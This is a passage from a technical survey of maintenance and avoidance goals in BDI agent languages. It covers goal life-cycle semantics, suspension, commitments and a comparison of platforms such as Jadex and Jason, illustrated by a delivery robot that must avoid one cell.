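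If the robot starts in B, no plan can carry out the delivery instruction, because ψ is false in the first state. The programmer therefore has to write achieve-then-maintain as two instructions, first one that achieves ¬p without maintaining anything and then the delivery instruction.

A program consists of many such instructions, linked into a network that may contain loops, and the agent chooses at run time which available one to pursue next. The plan for one instruction therefore has to leave every possible next one achievable. Suppose the robot's first instruction is to leave A and its second is to reach D while staying out of B. The robot can carry out the first by taking any of the three roads out of A. But from B or F it can no longer carry out the second, so the plan has to be `move(c)`.

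De Giacomo and colleagues give the example of a researcher who moves between home, work and the pub. She should never run out of fuel, and should avoid driving home from the pub. Each car trip lowers the fuel by one level, from full to low or from low to empty, so after driving to work she has to refuel before driving back, or the tank would be empty when she arrived. The ban on driving home also affects how she gets to the pub. The program records whether the last action was a drive, and this has to be false from the first state of the trip home. If she drove to the pub and did nothing else, the condition would already be violated when the trip home began. In the published solution, she gets to the pub by bus from home or on foot from work, and always takes the bus home.

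This comes closer to real avoidance than the constructs in BDI languages do. De Giacomo and colleagues compare their instructions with Goal(s, P, f), which looks similar if read as "achieve s while keeping f false". They point out that BDI interpreters only react when f becomes true and don't check in advance that P avoids it. They attribute this to efficiency, because a BDI agent has to choose its actions while running.

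Checking a whole program in advance can take a lot of computing time. Deciding whether suitable plans exist for it is EXPTIME-complete, even if every action has only one possible result. De Giacomo and colleagues also tested a faster method for such predictable domains, which calls an ordinary planner for one instruction at a time and backtracks when a later instruction is impossible. It worked well in domains with few dead ends.

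The hardest test was a delivery problem with two airplanes and a one-way flight. The program had to move all packages but one to a distant city, and then carry the last package back and forth between two other cities indefinitely. If both airplanes took the one-way flight, neither could carry the last package. About one in nine reachable states was a dead end of this kind. With two of the three planners, the method solved only the versions with few packages, and with the third it solved no version.

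The solution also depends on the map and the program staying the same. If the C–E road closes after the robot has set off, its plans for the delivery are no longer valid. De Giacomo and colleagues leave to future work the problem of adapting the plans when the program changes at run time, without recomputing them all.

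## When may a maintenance goal be suspended or dropped?

An agent drops an achievement goal when it believes the condition holds. A maintenance goal needs a different test, because the agent should keep the condition true while it holds and restore it if it fails. The reactive goal M(φ) has no DROP instruction, so an agent that adopts it keeps it permanently.

Most bans don't last that long. *An operational semantics for the goal life-cycle in BDI agents* (Harland, Morley and colleagues, 2013) therefore keeps the success condition S and the failure condition F of the six-argument construct, and lets the agent drop the goal when it believes either one. *Quantifying the progress of goals in intelligent agents* (Harland, Thangarajah and Yorke-Smith, 2022) explains that S means the goal has served its purpose and is no longer relevant. If the delivery robot should stay out of B while the floor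 is wet, S is "the floor is dry". Once the floor dries, the agent drops the goal as a success even if the robot has driven through B five times, because S tests only whether the ban is still needed.

As with the delivery goal, p is a bad choice for F, because the agent would drop the ban just when it should start getting the robot out. F should describe a state in which trying is pointless, such as "the robot's motor is dead".

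### The four states

Harland and colleagues write a maintenance goal as maintain(κ, φ, R, P, S, F), where φ is the condition to maintain, R is the recovery goal and P is the preventative goal. They add the argument κ, the context, which must hold before the agent activates the goal. The prediction mechanism π now belongs to the agent as a whole.

A maintenance goal is always in one of four states. In *Pending*, the agent has the goal but doesn't check φ yet. In *Monitoring*, it only watches φ, and in *Active*, it pursues R or P, both as before. In *Suspended*, it has set the goal aside. Achievement goals go straight from Pending to Active.

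| From | Operation | To | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pending | activate | Monitoring | κ holds and the agent decides to start |
| Monitoring | respond | Active | φ is false, or π predicts that it will be |
| Active | reactivate | Monitoring | R or P has succeeded |
| Pending, Monitoring, Active | suspend | Suspended | the agent decides |
| Suspended | reconsider | Pending | the agent decides |
| Suspended | reactivate | Monitoring | the agent decides |
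| Suspended | re-respond | Active | the agent decides to resume R or P |
| any of the four | drop | none | S or F holds, or the agent decides |
| any of the four | abort | none, after any clean-up | the agent decides |

The context κ is useful for conditional bans. With κ = "the floor is wet", the agent ignores B until the floor gets wet. But κ only controls when the goal starts, and no rule moves the goal back to Pending when the floor dries. The Jadex platform, by contrast, suspends a goal whenever its context becomes false and makes it available again when the context holds.

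### Three of the rules

A goal is now a tuple ⟨I, G, Rules, State, Plan⟩, with an identifier I, its type and arguments G, a single list of condition–operation pairs, its state and its current plan. These are the rules for responding, suspending and returning to Monitoring (the beliefs don't change, so they appear only in the premises):

$$\frac{\langle c, \text{RESPOND}\rangle \in \text{Rules} \qquad \text{Bel} \models c}{\langle I, G, \text{Rules}, \text{MONITORING}, \varepsilon\rangle \rightarrow \langle I, G, \text{Rules}, \text{ACTIVE}, (\neg\varphi : R,\ \varphi \wedge \pi(\neg\varphi) : P)\rangle}$$

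$$\frac{\langle c, \text{SUSPEND}\rangle \in \text{Rules} \qquad \text{Bel} \models c \qquad \text{State} \in \{\text{PENDING}, \text{MONITORING}, \text{ACTIVE}\}}{\langle I, G, \text{Rules}, \text{State}, \text{Plan}\rangle \rightarrow \langle I, G, \text{Rules}, \text{SUSPENDED}, \text{Plan}\rangle}$$

$$\frac{\langle c, \text{REACTIVATE}\rangle \in \text{Rules} \qquad \text{Bel} \models c \qquad \text{State} \in \{\text{ACTIVE}, \text{SUSPENDED}\}}{\langle I, G, \text{Rules}, \text{State}, \text{Plan}\rangle \rightarrow \langle I, G, \text{Rules}, \text{MONITORING}, \varepsilon\rangle}$$

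The plan in the first rule means "adopt R if φ is false, and P if φ holds but π predicts its failure". When the agent decides, it adds a belief such as suspend(I), and Rules contains the matching pair ⟨suspend(I), SUSPEND⟩. After the agent responds by adopting R or P, the condition for REACTIVATE is the success condition of that goal.

The agent may execute a step of a plan only when no goal can change state. This matters for the delivery robot, which could previously drive into B with a preventative goal already in its goal base. Let *stay-out* be the maintenance goal with φ = ¬p, let P be the goal to be in cell C, and add the pair ⟨active(*stay-out*), SUSPEND⟩ to the rules of *deliver*:

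| Step | Beliefs | *stay-out* | *deliver* | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | at(a) | Monitoring | Active, plan `move(b); move(d)` | respond, since π predicts p |
| 2 | at(a) | Active | Active, same plan | suspend *deliver* |
| 3 | at(a) | Active | Suspended | adopt and activate P |
| 4 | at(a) | Active | Suspended | plan and execute `move(c)` for P |
| 5 | at(c) | Active | Suspended | drop P, return *stay-out* to Monitoring |
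| 6 | at(c) | Monitoring | Suspended | reactivate *deliver* without its old plan |
| 7 | at(c) | Monitoring | Active, no plan | generate the plan `move(e); move(d)` |

Steps 1 and 2 are changes of state, so both have to happen before the robot can execute `move(b)`. Without the added pair, the robot could execute `move(b)` right after step 1. Step 6 also helps because the rule for resuming an achievement goal discards the old plan, so the robot makes a new one from where it is.

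If P were "be outside B", its success condition would already hold in A. *Stay-out* would go back to Monitoring as soon as it became active, respond to the same prediction, and go back again. No plan can run while goals keep changing state, so the agent could freeze. The 2022 article avoids this by letting P succeed when the agent predicts that φ will hold. Suspending the delivery may then be enough to achieve P while the robot is still in A. If the planner returns the short route again, the robot stays in A and the cycle repeats, which keeps the robot out of B but doesn't deliver the parcel.

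### Which goal gives way

The robot avoids B only because of the pair the programmer added, since the life cycle itself does not rank *stay-out* above *deliver*. Any other goal that might lead through B needs the same pair.

Harland and colleagues illustrate such priorities with a Mars rover modelled on NASA's Curiosity. The rover has a maintenance goal to keep its battery at 10% or more, and both R and P are the goal to charge it fully. During the third step of a four-step experiment, the rover predicts that the charge will fall too low. It suspends the experiment, charges, then resumes with a plan for the remaining steps. Later it suspends the experiment again to examine an interesting rock. Shortly before dusk it aborts the experiment, saves the partial results and returns to base. In a second version, the rover stays out overnight and suspends both science goals, but it continues to monitor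 the battery, which is critical to its survival.

The pairs are easy to get wrong. The intended ranking puts returning to base above examining rocks, but the printed rules suspend the return while the rover is examining a rock, so the rover might still be at the rock when night falls.

According to the 2022 article, it seems rational to suspend or abort an achievement goal that would make a maintained condition fail. An agent with several achievement goals may be able to find a subset that it can pursue safely. The life cycle doesn't require either response. It specifies what follows from a decision to suspend or drop a goal, but leaves that decision to the agent's designer. *A Computationally Grounded Model for Goal Processing in BDI Agents* describes GROVE, a stricter model whose possible runs are a subset of those the life cycle allows.

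If the agent should never set a ban aside, the programmer can remove the pairs for suspend(I), drop(I) and abort(I) from the goal's list. The goal then ends only through S or F, or through the failure of R or P.

### When a recovery is already under way

Suppose the robot is in B and carrying out R to get out. If the agent drops, aborts or suspends the maintenance goal, the rules make it do the same to R. The reverse doesn't hold. If the agent suspends only R, the maintenance goal remains Active. The robot may then sit in B indefinitely, because the agent adopts new recovery goals only when the maintenance goal is in the Monitoring state.

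Dropping R stops its plan at once, wherever the robot is, while aborting R runs a clean-up procedure first. *Aborting, suspending, and resuming goals and plans in BDI agents* (Harland, Morley and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of an office assistant program that has asked a manager to clear a paper for publication. If its user can no longer attend the conference, the program withdraws the request before it abandons the goal. For the robot in B, a sensible clean-up procedure would be to drive out. The rules assume that clean-up never fails, but driving out would fail if something blocked the exit.

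The published versions disagree about suspension and about what to do when R or P fails. The first row below is an earlier version of the life cycle, which Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues, in *Operational Behaviour for Executing, Suspending, and Aborting Goals in BDI Agent Systems*, published in 2011:

| Version | The agent suspends the maintenance goal | R or P fails |
|---|---|---|
| Thangarajah and colleagues, 2011 | it aborts R or P | it looks for another plan, and drops the maintenance goal if there is none |
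| Harland and colleagues, 2013 | it suspends R or P too | it drops the maintenance goal |
| Harland and colleagues, 2022 | it aborts R or P | it retries R or P, unless F includes the failure |

The 2013 version is risky for avoidance. Its agent drops an achievement goal when it finds no plan for it, and if it drops R before R succeeds, it also drops the maintenance goal. A cart that blocks the way out of B for one minute could therefore end the ban permanently. Retrying R is safer, unless B is something the agent can't leave, such as a pit. As future work, Harland and colleagues suggest trying R when P fails and dropping the maintenance goal only if R fails too.

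### What a suspended ban permits

While the goal is suspended, the agent doesn't check φ, because RESPOND applies only in Monitoring. The robot may plan the short route, drive into B and stay there without adopting a recovery goal. The agent still tests S and F, so it drops the suspended goal if the floor dries.

In the framework of van Riemsdijk and colleagues, "suspended" means almost the opposite. A suspended M(φ) becomes active when the agent believes ¬φ, so it corresponds to Monitoring here. Harland and colleagues argue that a goal that currently requires no action and a goal that the agent has set aside should be in different states. For a ban, this distinction determines whether the robot may enter B.

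Suspending the ban can be reasonable if B is a wet floor and someone there needs help, but not if B is a pit. To pause only its deliveries, an agent should suspend *deliver* and leave *stay-out* in Monitoring.

Under the standard rules, a suspended ban takes effect again only if the agent decides to resume it. The agent can attach a condition to the goal as a reminder to reconsider it, but if it never resumes the goal, the robot may keep driving through B long after the emergency is over. A programmer could add the pair ⟨nobody needs help, REACTIVATE⟩, but this operation also applies to active goals. It would send the goal back to Monitoring in the middle of a recovery, and the agent could again switch endlessly between the two states. The condition should therefore also require that the goal is suspended.

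If the robot is in B when the ban returns to Monitoring, the agent responds immediately. If the robot drove through B and out again while the ban was suspended, there is nothing to restore, and the goal has no record of the visit.

### Measuring progress on a goal that never finishes

An agent that has to choose between goals may want to know how far it has got with each. Thangarajah and colleagues proposed two percentages for maintenance goals in 2015:

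- A goal is *permanently complete* to the extent that its success condition is already true. For the rover with a rock and a canyon to explore, this is the share that fell from half to a fifth when it found more targets.
- A goal is *recovery complete* to the extent that the agent has restored φ. The figure is 0% when the rover stops to recharge and 100% once it has finished.

Since R and P are achievement goals, the agent can estimate the second percentage using the methods for achievement goals. One method uses the effects achieved so far, and another uses the resources consumed. If a recovery needs between 40 and 60 units of some resource and the agent has used 30, the recovery is between 50% and 75% complete in terms of effort. The 2022 article warns that resource use measures effort rather than results, since an agent can consume a lot without making progress. It rejects counting actions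 because driving to another site and switching on a light would each count as one. For a suspended goal, it suggests recomputing the figures when the agent resumes the goal.

A recovery can also need resources of its own. If recharging requires free memory, the rover could pause all its other goals first, or have a second maintenance goal that keeps enough memory free.

The percentages aren't very informative for avoidance. With S = "the floor is dry", the first percentage jumps from 0% to 100%, and for a permanent ban it stays at 0%. The second returns to 100% once the robot leaves B. Neither counts visits, so between visits a robot that drives through B every day can have the same percentages as one that has never been there.

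### When another agent depends on the goal

*Maintenance of Social Commitments in Multiagent Systems* (Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith, 2021) connects maintenance goals to promises between agents. In the paper, a maintenance goal has the form M(x, m, s, f), where agent x maintains m, with success condition s and failure condition f. The failure condition must be incompatible with both s and m. A robot banned from B therefore can't end the ban as failed while it believes it is outside B, although it can still choose to terminate the ban.

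This version has no Suspended state. A goal counts as suspended in any cycle in which the agent chooses no action for it. The agent still updates the goal's state, so the goal becomes active if m fails, even when the agent does nothing about it.

The promise is a *maintenance commitment*, S(x, y, l, m, d). Agent x commits to agent y that if l holds, x will maintain m until d. For example, in S(robot, cleaner, wet, ¬p, dry), the robot promises the cleaner that it will stay out of B while the floor is wet.

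In Telang and colleagues' main example, an engine manufacturer promises an airline to keep an engine running until the contract expires:

1. The airline offers to pay if the manufacturer makes this commitment.
2. The manufacturer makes it and adopts the goal M(manufacturer, engine running, expiry, engine dead).
3. The airline pays.
4. The engine stops. The maintenance goal becomes active, and the commitment enters a state called Sustain.
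5. The manufacturer adopts an achievement goal to get the engine running, and repairs it.
6. The maintenance goal returns to Monitoring, and the commitment leaves Sustain.

The breakdown in step 4 doesn't by itself violate the commitment, because maintaining m includes restoring it. This kind of commitment suits keeping an engine working, but a cleaner who wants no tyre marks at all needs a promise that none will be made.

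If a commitment expires or an agent cancels it, the agent terminates each maintenance goal that supports it, unless the goal also supports another commitment. While the commitment is in force and no existing goal covers m, the agent considers a new one under another rule. An agent that drops its ban too early should therefore adopt it again, because its commitment to the other agent still holds.

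Telang and colleagues call a configuration coherent when the agents' goals and commitments fit together in this way. They prove that whenever a run reaches an incoherent state, it later reaches a coherent one. In temporal logic this property is □◇coherent, which has the same form as the formula for a reactive maintenance goal. It allows goals and commitments to become incoherent any number of times.

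The result concerns only the match between goals and commitments. Telang and colleagues don't model the agents' physical actions or plans, and they don't reason about whether an agent succeeds. They also assume that no maintenance goal stays active forever and that none keeps returning to the active state forever. The second assumption excludes the robot that keeps driving in and out of B forever.

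## Is avoidance a goal type of its own, and what do current languages offer?

So far we have treated the ban on B as a maintenance goal with a negated condition. Some researchers suggest that avoidance doesn't fit the usual definition of a goal, and others keep bans out of the goal base and treat them as prohibitions. The robot should satisfy □¬p in each case, but the approaches differ on what the agent should do with that formula.

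### Avoidance as maintaining "not p"

One argument against a separate goal type for avoidance is that ¬◇p is equivalent to □¬p, so a language that can maintain any condition can already maintain ¬p.

KAOS, a method for working out what a planned system should do before anyone builds it, does have a separate pattern for avoidance. Its goal patterns are achieve, cease, maintain, avoid and optimise. Without the conditions that determine when each goal applies, four of them come down to these formulas:

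| KAOS pattern | Formula | For the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| achieve φ | ◇φ | get to D |
| cease φ | ◇¬φ | get out of B |
| maintain φ | □φ | keep the battery charged |
| avoid φ | □¬φ | stay out of B |

A programmer who writes "avoid B" as a goal to achieve ¬p has therefore written the KAOS pattern cease.

Braubach, Pokahr and colleagues (2005), in *Goal Representation for BDI Agent Systems*, consider cease and avoid useful because they let people describe goals naturally, but say both can be traced back to achieve and maintain. They call cease the negation of achieve and avoid the negation of maintain, which is true only if the negation applies to the condition φ. Negating the whole formula gives the opposite pairing, since ¬◇φ is □¬φ (avoid) and ¬□φ is ◇¬φ (cease).

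KAOS also groups its patterns by their effect, which places avoidance with maintenance. Achieve and cease goals generate behaviour, maintain and avoid goals restrict it, and optimise goals compare behaviours.

A separate type would also make the agent's behaviour depend on wording. "Keep the battery charged" and "avoid an empty battery" are the same requirement, so an agent shouldn't handle them differently. The battery and cell B do differ in what causes the failure. The battery runs down unless the robot acts, whereas the robot enters B only if it drives there or someone pushes it. This difference doesn't depend on whether the goal is phrased as a negation. A driver has to act to avoid running out of fuel, while keeping a seal unbroken only requires leaving it alone.

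Dastani and colleagues warn that a small set of goal types can be limiting, because achievement, maintenance and perform goals may be a poor fit for some goals in practical applications. But they express "don't book travel until the budget is approved" by combining their two existing basic types, so their work is better evidence for richer formulas than for a new basic type.

This view has a practical problem when a language's only maintenance construct is reactive. Translating "avoid B" into "maintain ¬p" then lets the robot leave B after entering it, but does not keep it from entering.

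### Avoidance as a type of its own

According to van Riemsdijk and colleagues, a goal represents runs that the agent has chosen to put effort into bringing about. They included effort because an agent with a goal "will typically not sit still and hope" for the right outcome. Effort also distinguishes a goal from a specification in software verification, which describes desired behaviour without the agent pursuing it.

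Braubach and Pokahr (2009), in *Representing Long-Term and Interest BDI Goals*, find this definition too restrictive. They point out that doing nothing could be better than any available action when the agent has an avoidance goal. They also argue that an agent can have a goal without any means of pursuing it, and may wait.

They direct the point about avoidance at the phrase "preferred progressions", where it isn't very convincing. A run in which the robot stands in A forever is still a run, and it satisfies □¬p, so it is among the preferred ones. The point is much stronger against the requirement of effort. A robot parked in A with nothing to deliver avoids B without trying, and it would be odd to conclude from this that it has no goal of avoiding B.

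One possible reply is that effort can be conditional. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues rely on a similar idea when they count suspended goals as goals because the agent activates them as soon as this is possible and useful. Similarly, the parked robot would make an effort to leave B if someone pushed it in. But this reply fails if B is a pit, because the robot only has to refrain from driving in, and no effort helps once it has fallen. A better test might be whether the goal affects the agent's decisions. The parked robot passes if it would reject `move(b)` because of the ban, even if it never has a reason to consider that move.

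Braubach and Pokahr cite van Lamsweerde's *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* (2001), a survey of the field that KAOS belongs to, for avoidance goals, but they don't define an avoidance type. The goal types in their own system are perform, achieve, query and maintain. Instead of a strict definition, they list properties that goals can have, such as being "action decoupled", which means that a goal can persist even though the agent can't contribute to it.

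This leads them to **interest goals**, which they take from a psychological model of emotions by Ortony, Clore and Collins. An agent with an interest goal expects that the result may happen if the agent refrains from counterproductive actions, but doesn't expect to bring it about. Wanting one's football team to win is an interest goal, whereas wanting to open a bottle is an active goal. In their example, a bookselling program has a goal to sell a particular book but no plan for achieving it. It waits for buyers, and a separate plan answers their requests. The goal succeeds when a sale goes through and fails if the deadline passes first.

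An interest goal is not an avoidance goal, because it succeeds when a particular result occurs, but it suits a temporary ban quite well. Suppose the robot has the interest goal "the floor in B dries" and no plan for achieving it. The goal is active while the floor is wet, and during that time it can keep conflicting goals from becoming active unless they are more important. When the floor is dry, the goal succeeds without any action by the robot.

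Such a conflict is between whole goals, but the delivery conflicts with the drying floor only if the robot takes the short route. If the programmer declares that the interest goal blocks *deliver*, the robot can't take the detour either. The programmer could write a separate delivery goal for each route and block only the one that goes through B, but that means checking the routes by hand.

### Avoidance as a prohibition

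A norm is a rule about what an agent must do (an obligation) or must not do (a prohibition). Norm-aware languages represent norms separately from goals. N-2APL, for example, extends 2APL with obligations, prohibitions and sanctions, which are penalties for violating a norm. The agent considers these when it decides which plans to carry out.

One argument for this arrangement is that bans usually come from someone other than the agent. The cleaner sets the rule "stay out of B", and it applies to the robot whether or not the robot is trying to accomplish anything. A rule also doesn't need to pass tests designed for goals, such as having a success condition or involving effort.

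Some design methods do not use goals. Braubach and colleagues cite Gaia, in which a designer gives each role *liveness properties*, which describe the states an agent has to bring about, and *safety properties*, which describe conditions that must always hold. The delivery would be a liveness property, and the ban on B would be a safety property.

Storing bans separately from goals can make conflicts harder to find. Braubach and Pokahr want an agent's adopted goals to be achievable together, and want the agent to know all its goals so that it can reason about them. If the robot is asked to wait in B, an agent that stores its ban on B among its goals can detect the conflict by comparing goals. If the ban is in a separate list, the agent has to check that list too.

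### What turns on the choice

If the ban is a maintenance goal, the agent can plan to get out of B or to stay out of it. A prohibition only makes some choices unacceptable. If someone pushes a robot into B, the robot may be violating the prohibition, but the prohibition doesn't supply a plan for leaving. The programmer would have to add an obligation to leave or a recovery goal.

Whether the robot may ever enter B depends more on how strict the ban is than on whether it is a goal or a norm. Suppose the road from C to E is closed, the delivery is worth 10 points to the robot's owner, and the sanction for entering B is 4 points. An agent that weighs the two should drive through B, but if the sanction were 15, it should stay out. An agent that filters its actions with a hard constraint never enters B voluntarily, however valuable the parcel is. Goals can be negotiable too, since a more important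 goal can override a less important one.

A sanction has the advantage of applying to individual choices. When the detour is open, the robot can weigh one extra move against the sanction and take the detour, which satisfies both the delivery goal and the ban. A ranking of whole goals doesn't let it make that comparison.

An achievement goal can succeed without any action if its condition already holds. Braubach and Pokahr write that the PRS architecture tests for this before processing any plans, although the published rules for a fragment of PRS contain no such test. They note that the test doesn't carry over directly to maintenance goals, because their conditions should hold most of the time. More generally, they argue that an agent shouldn't look for plans when a goal doesn't require any.

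By that principle, doing nothing is often the right way to pursue a maintenance goal, but it doesn't complete the goal. A prohibition is simpler, because a robot that never moves complies with it as fully as one that takes the detour. A definition of "goal" that requires effort excludes both cases unless it counts refraining as effort.

The formula alone seems to give little reason to make avoidance a new goal type, but the objection about inaction shows that avoidance needs different treatment at run time. A sensible design could store □¬p as an ordinary maintenance goal, use it to filter actions, and adopt a recovery goal if the filter fails.

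### The maintain goal in Jadex

Jadex, the platform developed by Braubach, Pokahr and their colleagues, treats goals as explicit objects. An adopted goal is *active*, an *option* (the agent has decided not to pursue it for now) or *suspended* (its context condition is false). Braubach and colleagues compare these states to an operating system's running, ready and blocked processes. The comparison fits because a suspended goal has to become an option again before the agent can activate it.

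An active maintain goal works as follows in the 2009 version:

| State | When the goal enters it | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | at the start, and after a successful recovery | watches the maintain condition |
| In Process | the maintain condition is false | selects and runs plans, usually one at a time |
| Paused | no plan is available and the *recur* setting is on | waits before looking for plans again |

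If *recur* is off and no plan restores the condition, the goal fails, so a cart that briefly blocks the exit from B could again end the ban. With *recur* on, the goal stays active. The programmer can have the agent look for plans again after a fixed delay, when a condition such as "the cart has gone" becomes true, or when another part of the program explicitly triggers the search.

A maintain goal can have two separate conditions. The **maintain condition** determines when the agent has to act, and the **target condition** determines when it may stop. For a battery, the XML notation looks like this:

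```
<maintaingoal name="keep_charged" recur="true" recurdelay="10000">
  <maintaincondition>$beliefbase.charge > 0.2</maintaincondition>
  <targetcondition>$beliefbase.charge >= 1.0</targetcondition>
</maintaingoal>
```

The delay is in milliseconds, so an agent with no usable plan looks again every ten seconds. The two conditions have these effects:

| Charge | Without the target condition | With the target condition |
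|---|---|---|
| 25%, running down | Idle | Idle |
| 19% | In Process | In Process |
| 21%, charging | Idle | In Process |
| 100% | – | Idle |

The target condition thus does the same job as the two thresholds in Jason's battery program.

For the ban on B, the maintain condition is ¬p. Like other reactive goals, this one doesn't stop the robot from taking the short route, but a target condition can improve the recovery. If the target condition is d, "the robot is in D", a plan that reverses into A doesn't complete the recovery but `move(d)` does, so the robot no longer has to drive in and out of B forever. It still drives through B once, because the target condition doesn't change when the recovery begins.

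The same limitation affects the example Braubach and colleagues use to introduce their goal types. One of the four main goals of their museum-cleaning robot is to be nice to people nearby, which includes not colliding with them. A maintain goal with the condition "not touching anyone" would trigger a response only after the first collision. The programmer could instead maintain a safe distance, as long as the robot can react to a breach of that distance before it collides with someone.

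Active Components' list of Jadex annotations for a development version of release 2.5 has separate entries for maintain, target, context, drop and recur conditions, and for goals that inhibit other goals. It has no entry for avoidance or for predicting a failure.

Jadex is still under development. MvnRepository's *Artifacts using jadex-util-bytecode version 4.0.241* lists the last release of its BDI component, BDIV3, as 8 September 2022. A newer series, 5.0, began with an alpha in March 2024 and had reached its fourth beta by 12 June 2026, according to MvnRepository's *BPMN*. The 5.0 dates are for the module that runs business process diagrams, so they are evidence that the platform is active, but not that maintain goals have changed.

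### The other languages

JACK and JAM descend from PRS. In their 2005 comparison, Braubach and colleagues list a maintain goal for JAM and a *preserve* goal for JACK, describing the latter as a passive version of maintenance. If JACK's goal works like passive preserve in PRS, the agent gives up the task when the condition fails. The 2012 paper on BDI-ATLES instead counts JACK among the platforms with reactive maintenance goals, but in either case the agent responds after the condition has failed.

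Braubach and colleagues also say that JACK, JAM and Jason lack explicit representations of goals, partly because the earliest BDI systems had to run on scarce computing resources. Without such a representation, an agent can't easily decide whether a ban matters more than a delivery. Their comparison of these languages is old, and they were arguing for their own platform, so it is weaker evidence for the JACK and JAM entries below than a current manual would be.

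2APL has only achievement goals, but a programmer can have the agent readopt a goal after each failure, as in Dastani's bomb example. GOAL as implemented in 2009 also has only achievement goals, though research extensions add temporally extended goals and maintenance goals with lookahead.

Jason has a plan pattern for maintenance. The release notes for Jason 3.3 (2024-02-21) list no new construct for maintenance or avoidance.

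| Language | Maintenance construct | Reactive or proactive | Direct support for avoidance | Version or date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jadex | maintain goal, with an optional target condition | reactive | none, though an active goal can block conflicting goals | 2009 paper; 2.5 annotations |
| JACK | preserve goal | reactive | none | comparisons from 2005 and 2012 |
| JAM | maintain goal | probably reactive, like most platforms of the time | none | comparison from 2005 |
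| 2APL | none; the programmer can re-adopt an achievement goal | reactive if written that way | none; N-2APL adds prohibitions | 2014 semantics |
| GOAL | none as implemented; maintenance and temporal goals in research extensions | proactive in the extensions | only in the extensions, as □¬p | implementation and temporal extension from 2009 |
| Jason | a plan pattern | reactive | none; `!~at(b)` is a goal to achieve ¬p | 3.3, February 2024 |

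In the standard version of any of these languages, a programmer therefore has to keep the delivery robot out of B by writing the ban into the conditions of every plan or action rule that could take it there. A maintenance goal, or a rule that re-adopts an achievement goal, can then handle the case where someone pushes the robot into B.
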